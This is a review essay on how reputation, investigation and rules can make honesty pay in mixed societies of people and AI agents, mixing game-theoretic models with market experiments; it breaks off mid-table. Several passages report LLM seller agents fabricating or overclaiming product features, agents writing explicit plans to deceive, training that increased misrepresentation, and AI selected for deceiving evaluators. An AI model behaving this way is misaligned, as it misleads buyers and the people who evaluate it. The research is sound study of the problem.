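# Reputation, sanctions and rules for honesty in mixed societies of people and machines

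## Why self-interested people and machines lie, and what can make honesty pay

A hybrid society is a population in which people and artificial agents interact and adapt to one another. In an online marketplace, for example, a seller can leave the product descriptions to a software agent, and the buyer cannot inspect the goods until they arrive. The seller's side therefore knows more about the goods than the buyer does, and can gain by misdescribing them. Economists have studied this problem among human traders for more than fifty years. Reputation, punishment and formal rules all help to keep human traders honest, but it is still unclear how much they help when some of the traders are machines.

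A seller can earn more by lying than by being honest. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market in which software agents are both the buyers and the sellers. A good item costs the seller 4 dollars to make and sells for 8, while a poor item costs 2 and sells for 3. Price follows the advertised quality, so the seller earns 4 from an honest sale of a good item, 1 from an honest sale of a poor one, and 6 from a poor item advertised as good. The buyer values a good item at 12 and a poor one at 4, so paying 8 leaves the buyer 4 better off if the item is good and 4 worse off if it is poor. Compared with an honest sale of a good item, the lie earns the seller 2 dollars more and leaves the buyer 8 dollars worse off. Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, ran a marketplace experiment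 with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales, and also observed AI agents deceiving.

### Honesty, deception and reputation

*Hybrid Societies* (Hamann, Khaluf and Botev, 2016) uses its title term broadly, for self-organising systems that mix natural and artificial parts or join people with technical systems. Sarkadi (2024) uses it more narrowly, for societies in which humans and machines adapt to each other's behaviour. The narrower sense is the one that matters for honesty, because a lie that works once changes what both sides do next.

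Deception means getting others to believe something false for one's own gain. Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as intentionally making a target believe what the deceiver takes to be false, in pursuit of some further goal. Under this definition, an agent that makes no such attempt is honest, even if it is wrong.

Intention is harder to ascribe to a program than to a crooked salesman. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, caution against assuming that machines have human intentions just because their conduct looks familiar. Researchers who test machines mostly use a measurable substitute for intention. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, set up a market where software agents write the descriptions of data-retrieval tools. Each seller agent sees a real sample of its own tool's output.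 If the description lists a field that the sample lacks, the researchers count an unsupported claim, which is their measure of dishonesty. If the description lists a field that the tool fails to return for most targets, they count an overclaim. This measures only inaccuracy, because a seller could honestly list a rarely returned field that happened to appear in its sample.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines fabrication differently. Its simulated merchants see only some of a product's true attributes, and an attribute that a merchant makes up does not count as fabrication if it happens to be true. By ordinary standards that merchant has still been dishonest, so the paper's figures probably understate dishonesty.

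Another kind of evidence is what agents write before they act. *Evolving Deception* (2026) sorts the written reflections of competing agents by strategy and reports an explicit choice to deceive in 80% of turns for one model and 60% for another. This suggests that the deception is not simply error. But the reflections are the agents' own accounts, and nobody can be sure that they match the process that produced the actions.

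Some misleading talk passes all of these tests. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) uses "deception" only for specific claims that are demonstrably false or contradict themselves. It classifies artificial urgency and unfair terms presented as generous ones as "manipulation". Fines and bad ratings are much easier to apply to claims that somebody can check.

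Honesty also differs from cooperation, which means giving something up so that others benefit. Someone can be honest without cooperating, for example by saying he won't chip in for the office coffee and then not doing so. A donor who gives 50 but claims to have given 500 is cooperating and lying. Most formal models include only acts of helping and refusing, with no statements that could be true or false, so their results are mainly about cooperation. They apply to honesty when a free-rider (someone who shares in a common good without contributing) passes for a contributor, or when telling the truth itself means giving something up to help others.

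An agent's reputation is what others believe about its past conduct and use to decide how to treat it. Reputation may be public, with one score that all observers share, or private to each observer. It depends on an assessment rule, which assigns good or bad standing based on the agent's actions.

### What self-interest means for a machine

A self-interested agent chooses, learns or copies whatever brings it the higher payoff. For people this is only roughly true. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, observe that people tend to follow norms of reciprocity and fairness even in anonymous one-off encounters, where free-riding is the economically rational choice. The payoff can include such motives. If lying feels bad enough that a person would pay 3 dollars to avoid it, a lie that earns 10 dollars is worth only 7 to that person.

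A program with fixed rules has no interests of its own and bids or answers as its author wrote it to. Its owner has interests, and keeps the program while it makes money and replaces it when it stops. Tsvetkova and colleagues write that market algorithms typically serve their owners without regard for anyone else. A penalty can change how such a program behaves only if it affects the person who can rewrite it.

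A reinforcement learner is a program that tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Its interest is whatever the reward measures. Pricing programs of this kind learn in simulations to keep prices above competitive levels without exchanging messages. Similarly, if a learner is rewarded for sales and false claims increase sales, its training favours false claims even if nobody programmed it to lie.

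In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches for real products, let simulated customers choose between pairs of pitches, and trained each model on the winners. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to 1.4% for one model. For the other it rose from 2.3% to 2.4%, or to 2.6% under a second training method. These increases are small, and the model with the larger rise barely sold better afterwards, winning 50.08% of contests against its untrained version. That fits poorly with the idea that it had learned that lying sells. The experiment is stronger evidence that training models on winning pitches increases misrepresentation than of how large the increase is.

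An LLM agent is an artificial agent that makes decisions using a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it. Such an agent usually gets its goal in words. Lei and colleagues told their sellers that their sole objective was to maximise total profit, and Tang and colleagues told theirs that the objective was to be selected more often. Agents given such goals do not necessarily pursue them as far as they can. In the reputation-only version of Lei's market, a lie earns more than any honest listing in every round, so a seller that maximised profit would sell only poor goods labelled as good. The sellers, all running on the model GPT-4o, made an average of about 46 counterfeit sales out of 357, or 13%. Tang's group gave the same sentence to sellers running on five commercial models, and because the incentive was also the same, the differences in their behaviour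 came from the models. Sellers on one model ended the Amazon market with 4.7 unsupported claims per description, while none of the other four averaged more than 0.8.

Yang and colleagues propose telling self-interest from obedience by putting the same merchant in two markets, one where fabrication lowers its rating and sales and one where it carries no penalty. An obedient merchant would be honest in both, while a self-interested one would be honest only where fabrication is penalised. Merchants under competitive pressure still fabricated at rates of 63 to 80% when their prompt told them to be honest. The penalty alone also had little effect, and merchants that could see their star rating fall mostly kept fabricating. Fabrication dropped only after the researchers added a short note, triggered by the falling score, that prompted the merchant to reconsider its recent behaviour. An LLM agent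 may need help to connect a loss with the conduct that caused it, a connection the usual economic models assume.

### When honesty pays

Suppose that a lie brings a one-off gain g, and that others discover it with probability q. Discovery costs the liar its good standing, which is worth v a year, from next year on and for ever. It may also bring a fine F. A payoff next year counts for only d times the same payoff today, with d between 0 and 1. The lost standing is therefore worth dv + d²v + d³v and so on, which sums to dv/(1 − d). Honesty pays when

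g ≤ q × (dv/(1 − d) + F).

If g = 10, v = 2 and d = 0.9, the value of permanently lost standing is 1.8/0.1 = 18. When others discover half of all lies (q = 0.5) and there is no fine, a liar gains 10 and expects to lose 9, so lying is the better choice. Raising q to 0.6 increases the expected loss to 10.8, which makes honesty the better choice. With q still at 0.5, any fine above 2 has the same effect.

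The condition applies to habitual lying as well as to a single lie. An agent that gets away with a lie keeps its good reputation and faces the same choice the next year, so if one lie is not worth the risk, repeated lies are not either.

Deterrence depends heavily on patience. At d = 0.8 the lost standing is worth only 8, so even certain discovery cannot outweigh a gain of 10. An agent about to leave the market has a d close to zero, so only the fine is left to deter it. Real sellers seem to respond to this weaker deterrence. Lei and colleagues cite a 2010 study of eBay by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu in which negative feedback rises by 44% before sellers exit. An agent that can return under a new identity is in much the same position as one that is leaving.

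The value of good standing, v, can also be zero. In Lei's market, buyers have far more money than they can spend on the available goods, so every item sells whatever the seller's rating. A rational seller there has no reason to care about its rating, so without a fine, no rate of discovery can deter lying. This also weakens the market as a test of reputation.

A second version of the market does have something like a fine. Sellers can stake 8 dollars on the claim that an item is good, and they forfeit the stake if a buyer successfully challenges it. The gain from lying, g, is 2 (6 instead of 4) and F is 8, so honesty pays once the chance of a challenge, q, exceeds one quarter, which is the threshold that Lei and colleagues derive. That threshold holds for a single item, but g depends on everything the liar could do with the same resources. A seller in this market has 18 dollars a round for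 production, enough for four good items or nine poor ones. If the stakes do not come out of the same budget, the seller can earn 16 honestly or expect 9 × (6 − 8q) from lying, and honesty pays only when q exceeds about 0.53.

The discovery rate q can also depend on reputation. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, and under their assumptions a misled buyer is about 4.6 times less likely to complain about a seller at the top of the scale than about one at the bottom. This figure is an input to their model, and nobody has measured it. If it were right, the agents with the most reputation to lose would have the least to fear from lying. A discovery rate of 0.6 for an unknown seller would fall to 0.13 for a top-rated one, and the expected loss in the example above would fall from 10.8 to about 2.3.

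### Two games

Most of the theory uses two simple games. In one, the donation game, a player may pay a cost c to give another player a larger benefit b. Suppose c = 1, b = 3, and each player gets one turn as donor. If both help, each ends up with 2, and if neither helps, both get nothing. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 3. Refusing saves a player 1 whatever the other does, so two self-interested strangers both refuse, even though both would be better off if both helped. This may change if third parties watch. Under indirect reciprocity, people help those who are known to have helped others, so a player who gives up 1 today can later receive 3 from somebody else.

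In the public goods game, players contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied and divided equally among all of them, including those who gave nothing. Suppose four players have 10 tokens each and the pot doubles. If all contribute everything, each ends with 20, and if nobody contributes, each stays at 10. If three contribute everything and one gives nothing, the pot grows from 30 to 60 and everyone receives 15, so the free-rider ends with 25. Each token in the pot returns only half a token to the player who gave it, so contributing always leaves that player with less, even though it increases the group's total.

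Neither game as it stands involves lying, since a player who openly keeps his tokens deceives nobody. Players have a reason to deceive once they act on what they believe about one another, because a free-rider then gains by looking like a contributor. *The evolution of deception* (Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) studies this in public goods games. Some models add interrogators, who give up part of their payoff to investigate apparent contributors and punish the frauds.

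### How an evolutionary simulation works

Much of the evidence comes from evolutionary simulations, in which agents do not reason. Each agent has a strategy, such as "always help" or "never help". If 100 agents, half of each kind, play the donation game in every pair and in both roles, a helper averages about 0.5 per encounter and a refuser about 1.5. In the next step, called social learning, one agent looks at another, chosen at random, and may copy its strategy. A common rule sets the probability of copying at 1/(1 + e^(−sx)), where x is how much better the other agent did and s is the strength of social learning. Here x is 1, so a helper that looks at a refuser copies it with probability 0.52 if s is 0.1, 0.73 if s is 1, and almost 1 if s is 10. Occasionally an agent switches strategy at random, so that no strategy disappears for good. The researcher repeats this process a very large number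 of times and records how common each strategy is in the long run.

In this basic version, refusers get a payoff about 1 higher than helpers whatever the mix, and helping survives only because of the random switches. A modeller then adds a reputation score, a punisher or a few machines that always help, and checks whether the long-run frequencies change.

The same logic explains why lying can spread without anyone intending it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers AI systems whose reproductive success is the sum of two independent parts, real capability and skill at deceiving their evaluators. Selection then drives the population towards the maximum of both. This result follows quickly from the assumption that deception aids reproduction, so the way to prevent it is to stop deception from being rewarded.

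Such a simulation can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce an outcome, and how far the outcome depends on each of them, but not that people or machines meet those assumptions. A long-run frequency of 80% contributors therefore does not predict the share in any actual marketplace. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), who work with these models, call them highly stylised in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, noting that they typically place simple hard-coded agents among adaptive ones and treat the artificial agents as independent of one another. Real artificial agents may share an owner, and when a company updates its AI model, thousands of them change overnight without copying one another.

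Markets of LLM agents, such as those of Lei, Tang and Yang, are a different kind of simulation. They test how particular models behave under particular prompts, often in only a few runs (five per condition in Lei's), and provide little evidence about where a population would settle in the long run.

### Where the views part

There are four main views on how to make honesty worthwhile for self-interested people and machines. The first relies on reputation, so that known liars lose other people's help and business. The second relies on investigation and punishment, which raise q and F. The third relies on institutional rules that set penalties and duties in advance. The fourth relies on placing honest machines among people to change the behavior that others encounter and copy. These views differ on four factual questions: whether people extend reputation to machines at all, whether people lie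 more to machines and through them, whether artificial agents respond to reputation and sanctions, and whether anyone can keep the reputation record accurate.

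## The case for reputation

People can discipline selfish members of a group without a central enforcer by finding out how others have behaved and refusing to deal with those who behaved badly. Giardini, Conte and Paolucci (2017), in *Reputation for Complex Societies*, treat reputation as a distributed instrument for social order. They trace the need for it back to the eleventh century, when Maghribi traders along the Mediterranean coast, like buyers on auction sites today, dealt with people who knew more about the goods than they did.

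The case for reputation comes from theorists of indirect reciprocity, who want to explain why people help strangers they will never meet again, and from designers of online markets, who want strangers to be able to trade safely. Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, argue that reputations passed from person to person can deter cheating where people trade often but rarely with the same partner, and can discourage dishonest traders from entering the market. In both accounts, people behave well out of self-interest, provided that others can learn about their past conduct.

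### How help returns through third parties

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, simulated 100 players of the donation game, in which a donor can give up c so that a recipient gains b. Every player has an image score that all the others can see. It starts at 0, rises by 1 when the player helps and falls by 1 when the player refuses. Each player also has a fixed threshold and helps only recipients whose score is at least that high. Players with a threshold of −5 help everybody, and those with +6 help nobody. At the end of each generation, players leave offspring in proportion to their payoff.

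In one run, helping lowered a player's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. Players averaged only 2.5 interactions each, so the same two almost never met twice, and helpers could not expect recipients to return the favour. Even so, by generation 166 every player had a threshold of 0, the strictest at which a player still helps a stranger with no record.

Nowak and Sigmund then worked out when helping benefits the helper in a simpler version with only two scores, good and bad. A player's score is good if they helped the last time they were the donor, and bad if they refused. Defectors never help, while discriminators help anyone they do not know to be bad. A discriminator knows a given recipient's score with probability q.

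Suppose that everyone is a discriminator and one player considers refusing. The refusal saves c. The bad score then lasts until the player's next turn as donor, and because players are donors and recipients equally often, that means one turn as recipient on average. On that turn the donor knows about the refusal with probability q and withholds b. Refusing therefore saves c and loses qb, so helping pays when

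q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, refusing to help loses more than it saves only if the chance of knowing a partner's reputation exceeds one third. If donors know half of all scores, a refusal saves 1 and loses 1.5 on average. If they know a quarter, it loses only 0.75. This is the same comparison as for lying in the previous section, except that bad standing lasts one turn instead of forever and there is no fine.

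This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Players must also expect more than (bq + c)/(bq − c) rounds on average. With the same costs and benefits, that means more than 2 rounds if donors know every score, 5 if they know half, and 11 if they know 40%. Discriminators must also start above a minimum share of the population, which in long games is close to c/(bq), or two thirds when q is 0.5. A few discriminators among defectors therefore do worse than the defectors, so reputation is better at protecting existing cooperation than at starting it.

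This result concerns helping, but it also applies to honesty when telling the truth means giving something up to benefit someone else. For example, if the traders in Lei and colleagues' market took turns as buyer and seller, c/b would be one quarter, because honesty costs the seller 2 dollars and is worth 8 dollars to the buyer.

### Four rules for judging the same act

Nowak and Sigmund themselves noticed a weakness in image scoring. A discriminator who refuses to help a bad player loses standing, just as if he had refused a good one. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015), in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, show why this undermines the rule. If a good name is worth more than c, a player should help everyone, including known defectors, because any act of help earns the good name. If it is worth less than c, he should help nobody. Discriminating is not the best choice in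 either case, yet the system depends on players who do it.

In Nowak and Sigmund's longer simulations, which include random changes of strategy, cooperation comes and goes. Players who help everybody spread by chance among the discriminators, since nothing selects against them. Once they are common, defectors can exploit them and take over, until discriminators return. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts that later theorists also found that image scoring does not stabilise cooperation if players sometimes fail to give help they meant to give.

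The usual fix is to consider the recipient's reputation as well as the act when judging the donor. Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, compare image scoring with three rules that do this. The table gives the donor's new reputation under each rule.

| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
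|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

The rules differ only when the recipient has a bad reputation. Under simple standing, a donor keeps a good reputation whether or not he helps. Stern judging requires him to refuse. Shunning is the harshest, because the donor gets a bad reputation whatever he does.

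The theory is well developed for public assessment, where everybody shares one verdict on each player. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) gives a complete mathematical account of which rules are stable in that setting, including when players make mistakes in acting or judging. Online markets come fairly close to public assessment, since every buyer can look up the same score.

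### Evidence from eBay and the laboratory

Market designers have an advantage over village gossips because a website can add up reports at almost no cost and show the total to millions of people, while word of mouth loses information at every step. In eBay's early years, buyers and sellers could rate each other +1, 0 or −1 after each sale, and the site displayed the seller's positives minus negatives on every listing.

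*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports the first randomised field experiment on an online reputation system. John Swanson, a co-author, was an established dealer in vintage postcards with a feedback score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He prepared 200 pairs of closely matched lots and chose at random which lot of each pair to sell under his own name and which under one of seven new identities. He offered the two lots in different weeks, with the same starting price and information, and gave all buyers the same service.

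Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established identity, or roughly $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. It also sold 63% of its lots, against 56% for the new identities. The 8.1% estimate is imprecise. It passes a one-sided significance test at the 5% level, but its 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to nearly 20%. Part of the premium may also have come from some of Swanson's old customers relying on their own experience of him rather than the public score. Buyers who had rated him before accounted for 24% of the bidding on his own listings but only 11% on the others.

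The experiment improves on the fifteen earlier studies that Resnick and colleagues review, nearly all of which compared the prices that different sellers obtained. Most of those studies found that buyers paid more to better-rated sellers, but three found no effect of positive ratings. In one study of collectible coins, a third negative rating cut the price by about 11%. Experienced sellers also tend to write better listings and answer questions faster, so researchers who compare sellers can easily mistake the effect of those skills for an effect of the rating. The experiment avoids this problem because Swanson sold under all eight names, with the same skills each time.

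It is unclear whether a premium of this size deters fraud. A dealer who sells 30 lots a week at $15 each earns about $36 a week more because of a good name. If a single fraud were certain to destroy that name, taking $15 and sending nothing would be a bad bargain. But defrauding all 30 buyers at once would yield $450, more than the premium brings in over twelve weeks. A single fraud is also unlikely to ruin a score of 2,000. Resnick and colleagues leave the question open because they had no figures for the profit from cheating or for the number of frauds that a good name survives.

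A second experiment raises more doubts. The researchers bought lots from three of the new identities and left one or two negative ratings on each, complaining that the goods did not match the description. They then offered 35 more matched pairs. The identities with negative ratings sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, with no measurable difference in what buyers would pay. Buyers had good reason to care about the ratings, because in Resnick and Zeckhauser's earlier data, fairly new sellers with a clean record received a neutral or negative rating on 0.7% of sales, against 2.5% for those who already had one such rating.

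The sample was small, and the complaints came from accounts that had no history themselves. But Resnick and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that most buyers never clicked through to the details. The site displayed only the net score, which one negative rating barely changes. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found that the percentage of negative ratings began to affect prices only after eBay started to display it in 2003. In Nowak and Sigmund's terms, the effect of reputation depends on the chance that a buyer knows the record, which can be low even when the record is complete and free to read.

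Prices show how buyers react to reputation, but a defender of reputation also needs evidence that it improves conduct. Some of that evidence comes from the laboratory. Resnick and colleagues cite two experiments in which strangers trusted more and cheated less when they could see each other's past play, though in one experiment they still did worse than partners who met repeatedly. Giardini, Conte and Paolucci cite a study by Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues in which reputation raised the quality of the goods that people sold.

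Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, tested how reputation affects cooperation in a video game. Five players collect apples from an orchard, but the apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. Groups of people kept the apples growing when they could see who each player was and how much each had cleaned, but failed when they were anonymous. This is good evidence that being identifiable changes what people do. Groups of reinforcement learners showed the same difference, but only because the researchers had added a penalty for having a worse reputation than the others. Most learning programs do not cooperate in this game at all.

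Outside markets and laboratories the evidence is mixed. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* (Giardini, Balliet and colleagues, 2021) cites field studies in which Californian cattle ranchers and college rowing teams gossiped about members who let the group down. It also describes research in Dominica that compared people's cooperative acts with their reputations and found that the simple models did not capture how those reputations formed.

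### When observers disagree

Without a common record, each observer forms an opinion from what they happen to see. Nowak and Sigmund also simulated this, with about ten randomly chosen players watching each interaction and every player keeping their own scores. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100. In a larger group, the same ten observers are a smaller share of the players who later have to decide whether to cooperate.

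Ignorance can also lead people who follow the same rule to think badly of each other. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cora all judge by simple standing and begin with good opinions of one another. Ben refuses to help Ana for no good reason. Cora was not there and still thinks well of him. Later Ben needs help and Ana refuses, as the rule allows. Cora sees Ana refuse someone she considers good, so she now thinks Ana is bad. When Ana next needs help, Cora refuses her. Ana knows that she did nothing wrong and concludes that Cora is bad too.

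Two of the three have now fallen out, although both followed the rule. Ben, the only one who behaved badly, still has Cora's good opinion. Theorists call this the punishment dilemma. Players have to refuse bad recipients to deter them, but a refusal looks like wrongdoing to anyone who thinks well of the recipient. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes how such disagreements multiply, because each one affects how observers interpret later acts.

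Private assessment severely reduces cooperation in models. Pires and Santos simulated 100 players who made mistakes in 1% of their actions and 1% of their judgments. Under public assessment, cooperation became more common as the benefit of helping rose relative to the cost. Under private assessment, it stayed close to zero for the rules that repair image scoring under public assessment (simple standing, shunning and stern judging), even when the benefit was far larger than the cost. Only image scoring did better, because an observer who judges the act alone needs no opinion of the recipient. Even then, the benefit had to be many times the cost before players helped as often as they refused.

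One reply is that people tell each other what they have seen. If Ana tells Cora what Ben did before Cora judges Ana's refusal, Cora sees that it was justified and the quarrel never starts. Giardini, Balliet and colleagues describe gossip as an important channel for reputation in large groups, where people can observe little for themselves. Gossip helps as long as it reduces disagreement faster than mistakes create it, even if it doesn't reach everybody or settle every case.

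The other reply is to pool opinions into one rating. A pooled rating is more accurate than a single opinion. If three observers each independently misjudge an act 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. More importantly, everyone then acts on the same verdict. Even a mistaken verdict does less harm when everyone shares it, because nobody mistakes the refusals that follow for new offences. Pires and Santos add a third possibility, an artificial agent that treats people according to its own consistent judgments. Gossip and pooled ratings both help only if the reports are mostly true, and people can lie in a review as easily as in a product description.

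The dilemma is also less general than the models suggest, because it arises only where refusing to help someone can damage one's own reputation, as among neighbours or colleagues who are expected to help one another. A shopper who avoids a badly rated seller loses no standing, and usually nobody notices. Giardini, Balliet and colleagues distinguish indirect reciprocity from models of "competitive altruism", in which people choose their partners and compete to be chosen. Most online markets look more like competitive altruism. Disagreement can still make buyers' choices in these markets less accurate, but it does not turn buyers against one another.

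### Good behaviour only where others can see it

A shared record still leaves out whatever nobody saw. In Ohtsuki and colleagues' model, a share p of interactions is public, and others always observe what the donor does. The rest are private, and others observe them only with probability q. The overall probability that others observe an act is therefore q̄ = p + (1 − p)q. The model's population agrees about the acts it observes.

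An "honest" player in this model helps good recipients and refuses bad ones, both in public and in private. A "hypocrite" does the same in public but refuses everyone in private. The model is about cooperation, but the hypocrite also deceives others by passing for a contributor while giving nothing in private.

Consider a player with a good name who meets a good recipient in private. Helping costs c. Refusing costs nothing unless somebody sees it, which happens with probability q. The player then loses b in each round until others see him do something good, and that takes 1/q̄ rounds on average. The expected loss is qb/q̄, so the honest strategy can resist hypocrites when

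b/c > q̄/q.

With b = 3, c = 1 and half of all interactions public, a private refusal loses as much as it saves when others see a fifth of private acts. If they see a quarter, q̄ is 0.625 and the refusal loses 1.2 on average, more than the 1 it saves. If they see only a tenth, q̄ is 0.55 and the average loss is about 0.55, so hypocrisy is the better strategy.

This condition is easier to satisfy than Nowak and Sigmund's older one, which requires b/c to exceed 1/q. When q is a quarter, b/c must exceed 4 in their model but only 2.5 here. In the older model an observer always updates the donor's reputation, but people sometimes fail to remember it. Here there may be no observer, which can hurt the defector too, because a player with a bad reputation keeps it until somebody sees him behave well.

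The condition also implies that honesty in private becomes harder to sustain when more of life is public, because public interactions give a hypocrite who has been caught a quick way to restore his reputation. With b/c still at 3, others need to see only about 5% of private acts to sustain it if a tenth of interactions are public, but 31% if nine tenths are.

Even where honesty is stable, a population may not become honest. Hypocrisy is stable when b/c exceeds q̄/p, which also holds in the example where others see a quarter of private acts. Never helping anyone is stable under every assessment rule. Where the population ends up therefore depends on where it starts. Ohtsuki and colleagues examined 256 assessment rules, some of which treat public and private acts differently. Hypocrisy is stable under 48 of them and honesty under 9, all of which combine simple standing, stern judging and shunning.

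Ohtsuki and colleagues call for experiments that mix public and private interactions to test these predictions. If the predictions hold in markets, a seller would do best to describe accurately what the buyer can check on opening the parcel and exaggerate what shows only a year later, such as how long a battery lasts. Thousands of good ratings for the first kind of claim would be little evidence of honesty in the second. They would even make the exaggeration safer, because new praise for prompt and accurate delivery could quickly bury a complaint about the battery. A market designer who wanted honest claims about batteries would do better to collect ratings after a year than to collect more in the first week.

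## The case for investigating and punishing deception

Reputation reflects only conduct that others observe, so a hypocrite can keep a good name by behaving well in public. Advocates of investigation conclude that somebody has to check whether apparent cooperators are genuine and penalise those who are not.

Checking takes time and money, though, and everybody benefits from it, including those who never check anyone. The case for investigation therefore depends on whether self-interested agents would check each other, and whether the resulting honesty is worth the time and money.

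### Why cooperation attracts hidden cheats

Any arrangement that rewards cooperators also rewards those who can pass for them. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) models this with pairs of players who meet repeatedly. Conditional cooperators give up c so that their partner gains b, but try not to help defectors. Open defectors and deceivers never help, but deceivers give up k to hide this, for example by waiting until nobody is watching or by lying about what they did.

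Cooperators make mistakes. They help an open defector in a share s of encounters, and they miss a hidden defection with probability h, so they help a deceiver in a share s + h − sh of encounters. In a population of cooperators, a rare deceiver therefore does better than the others when

b(s + h − sh) − k > b − c.

With b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2, a cooperator earns 1. If cooperators miss 80% of hidden defections, a deceiver gets help in 84% of encounters and earns 1.26 − k, where k is the payoff it loses by hiding its defection. The deceiver therefore does better than a cooperator as long as k is below 0.26. If cooperators miss only half of hidden defections, a deceiver earns at most 0.9, which is less than a cooperator earns even when k is zero.

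If deceiving works better than cooperating, deceivers replace the cooperators and soon have nobody left to fool. Open defectors then do better, because they spend no effort on pretending, and they replace the deceivers. Deception lasts only if it gets harder as it becomes more common. In one version of their model, McNally and Jackson assume that cooperators detect a larger share of hidden defections as deceivers become more common, from none when deceivers are very rare to all when everyone deceives. Cooperators and deceivers can then coexist. With the values above and k = 0.15, the population settles at about 60% cooperators and 40% deceivers.

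McNally and Jackson also looked for a link between cooperation and deception in 24 species of non-human primates. They scored each species from 0 to 3 for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. The more cooperative species had more recorded deception, even after allowing for brain structure and how much researchers had studied each species. They treat this as only initial support, because almost all the records of deception are anecdotes.

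Both the model and the primate scores concern cheating on cooperation. *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (Capraro, Perc and Vilone, 2019) models false statements directly, with senders who can lie and receivers who can disbelieve them. When lies benefit the sender at the receiver's expense, most senders end up lying and most receivers stop believing them, so even an honest sender would have trouble convincing anyone.

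### What it costs to deceive and to investigate

Sarkadi and colleagues added interrogators to a society with hidden cheats. In their public goods games, groups of five come from a population of 100. Each player can contribute 1 to a pot, which triples and is then shared equally. Players can also sit out for a fixed payoff of 0.3. Cooperators contribute and pay a small tax towards enforcement. Open defectors contribute nothing and risk punishment. Deceivers also contribute nothing, but they look like cooperators, so ordinary punishers leave them alone and only interrogators can catch them.

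Sarkadi and colleagues think of the pot as shared knowledge, to which cooperators add true information and deceivers add false information. But the agents in their model don't make statements, so the results apply to honesty only in the sense of not pretending to be a contributor.

The cost of deceiving has two parts. One is cognitive load, the effort of keeping up a false front:

cognitive load = apparent cooperators × share of open defectors × (1 − skill).

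Skill runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well deceivers communicate. The share of open defectors matters because people are assumed to be more suspicious where open defection is common. The other part is leakage, the evidence that deceivers give away:

leakage = interrogators × (1 − skill) × penalty.

Here 1 − skill is the risk of getting caught, and the penalty is 0.8. A player meets only 4 of the other 99 agents in a game, so the model multiplies both parts by 4/99.

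Suppose that 20 of the 100 agents defect openly, nobody sits out and deceivers have a skill of 0.5. The other 80 agents all look like cooperators. Without interrogators, the cognitive load is 80 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 8, which lowers a deceiver's payoff by 8 × 4/99, or about 0.32. A deceiver avoids the contribution of 1 and the cooperator's tax of 0.02, so deceivers do much better than cooperators. At this level of skill, they always do better without interrogators, because the loss from cognitive load peaks at about 0.51, when half the population defects openly.

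Each interrogator adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the total before scaling. Deception remains advantageous until there are 44 interrogators, more than half of the apparent cooperators. A larger penalty lowers that number, to 10 if the penalty is 3.5 instead of 0.8.

Punishing only open defection makes matters worse. A peer punisher is a player who gives up 0.7 to take 0.7 from each open defector. With 12 peer punishers in the same example, a player loses more by defecting openly than by deceiving, so a free-rider who responds to incentives would start to pose as a cooperator.

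Interrogating also greatly reduces an agent's payoff. Cooperators and deceivers look alike, so an interrogator loses 0.5 for each one it checks, and another 0.5 for punishing each deceiver that the check exposes. Suppose the example has 44 interrogators, 18 cooperators and 18 deceivers. After scaling by 4/99, each interrogator loses about 0.91 on top of its contribution, and gets back less than 0.01 from the cooperators' taxes. Interrogators thus earn about 0.88 less than the cooperators they protect, and less than they would by sitting out. Agents who copy whoever does better would soon give up interrogating.

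### Who does the policing

Sarkadi and colleagues ran six versions of the game, each with a different set of strategies. Some include pool punishers, who pay 0.7 in advance in every game towards a common punishing body, whether or not anyone defects. Two versions replace the separate punishers and interrogators with hybrids that do both jobs. Pool hybrids pay in advance to punish open defectors, while peer hybrids punish them case by case.

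Each version started with 100 open defectors and ran for 100,000 games, and the researchers repeated this 1,000 times. Agents always copy a better strategy under strong social learning but sometimes fail to under weaker learning. The table gives the average long-run shares. Cooperative strategies include all punishers and interrogators, and free-riders include both open defectors and deceivers. The remaining agents sit out.

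| Version of the game | Cooperative, strong learning | Free-riding, strong learning | Cooperative, weaker learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer and pool punishers, no deceivers | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| The same, with deceivers | 19.5% | 61.8% | 19.3% |
| Deceivers, interrogators and pool punishers | 18.7% | 59.4% | 18.7% |
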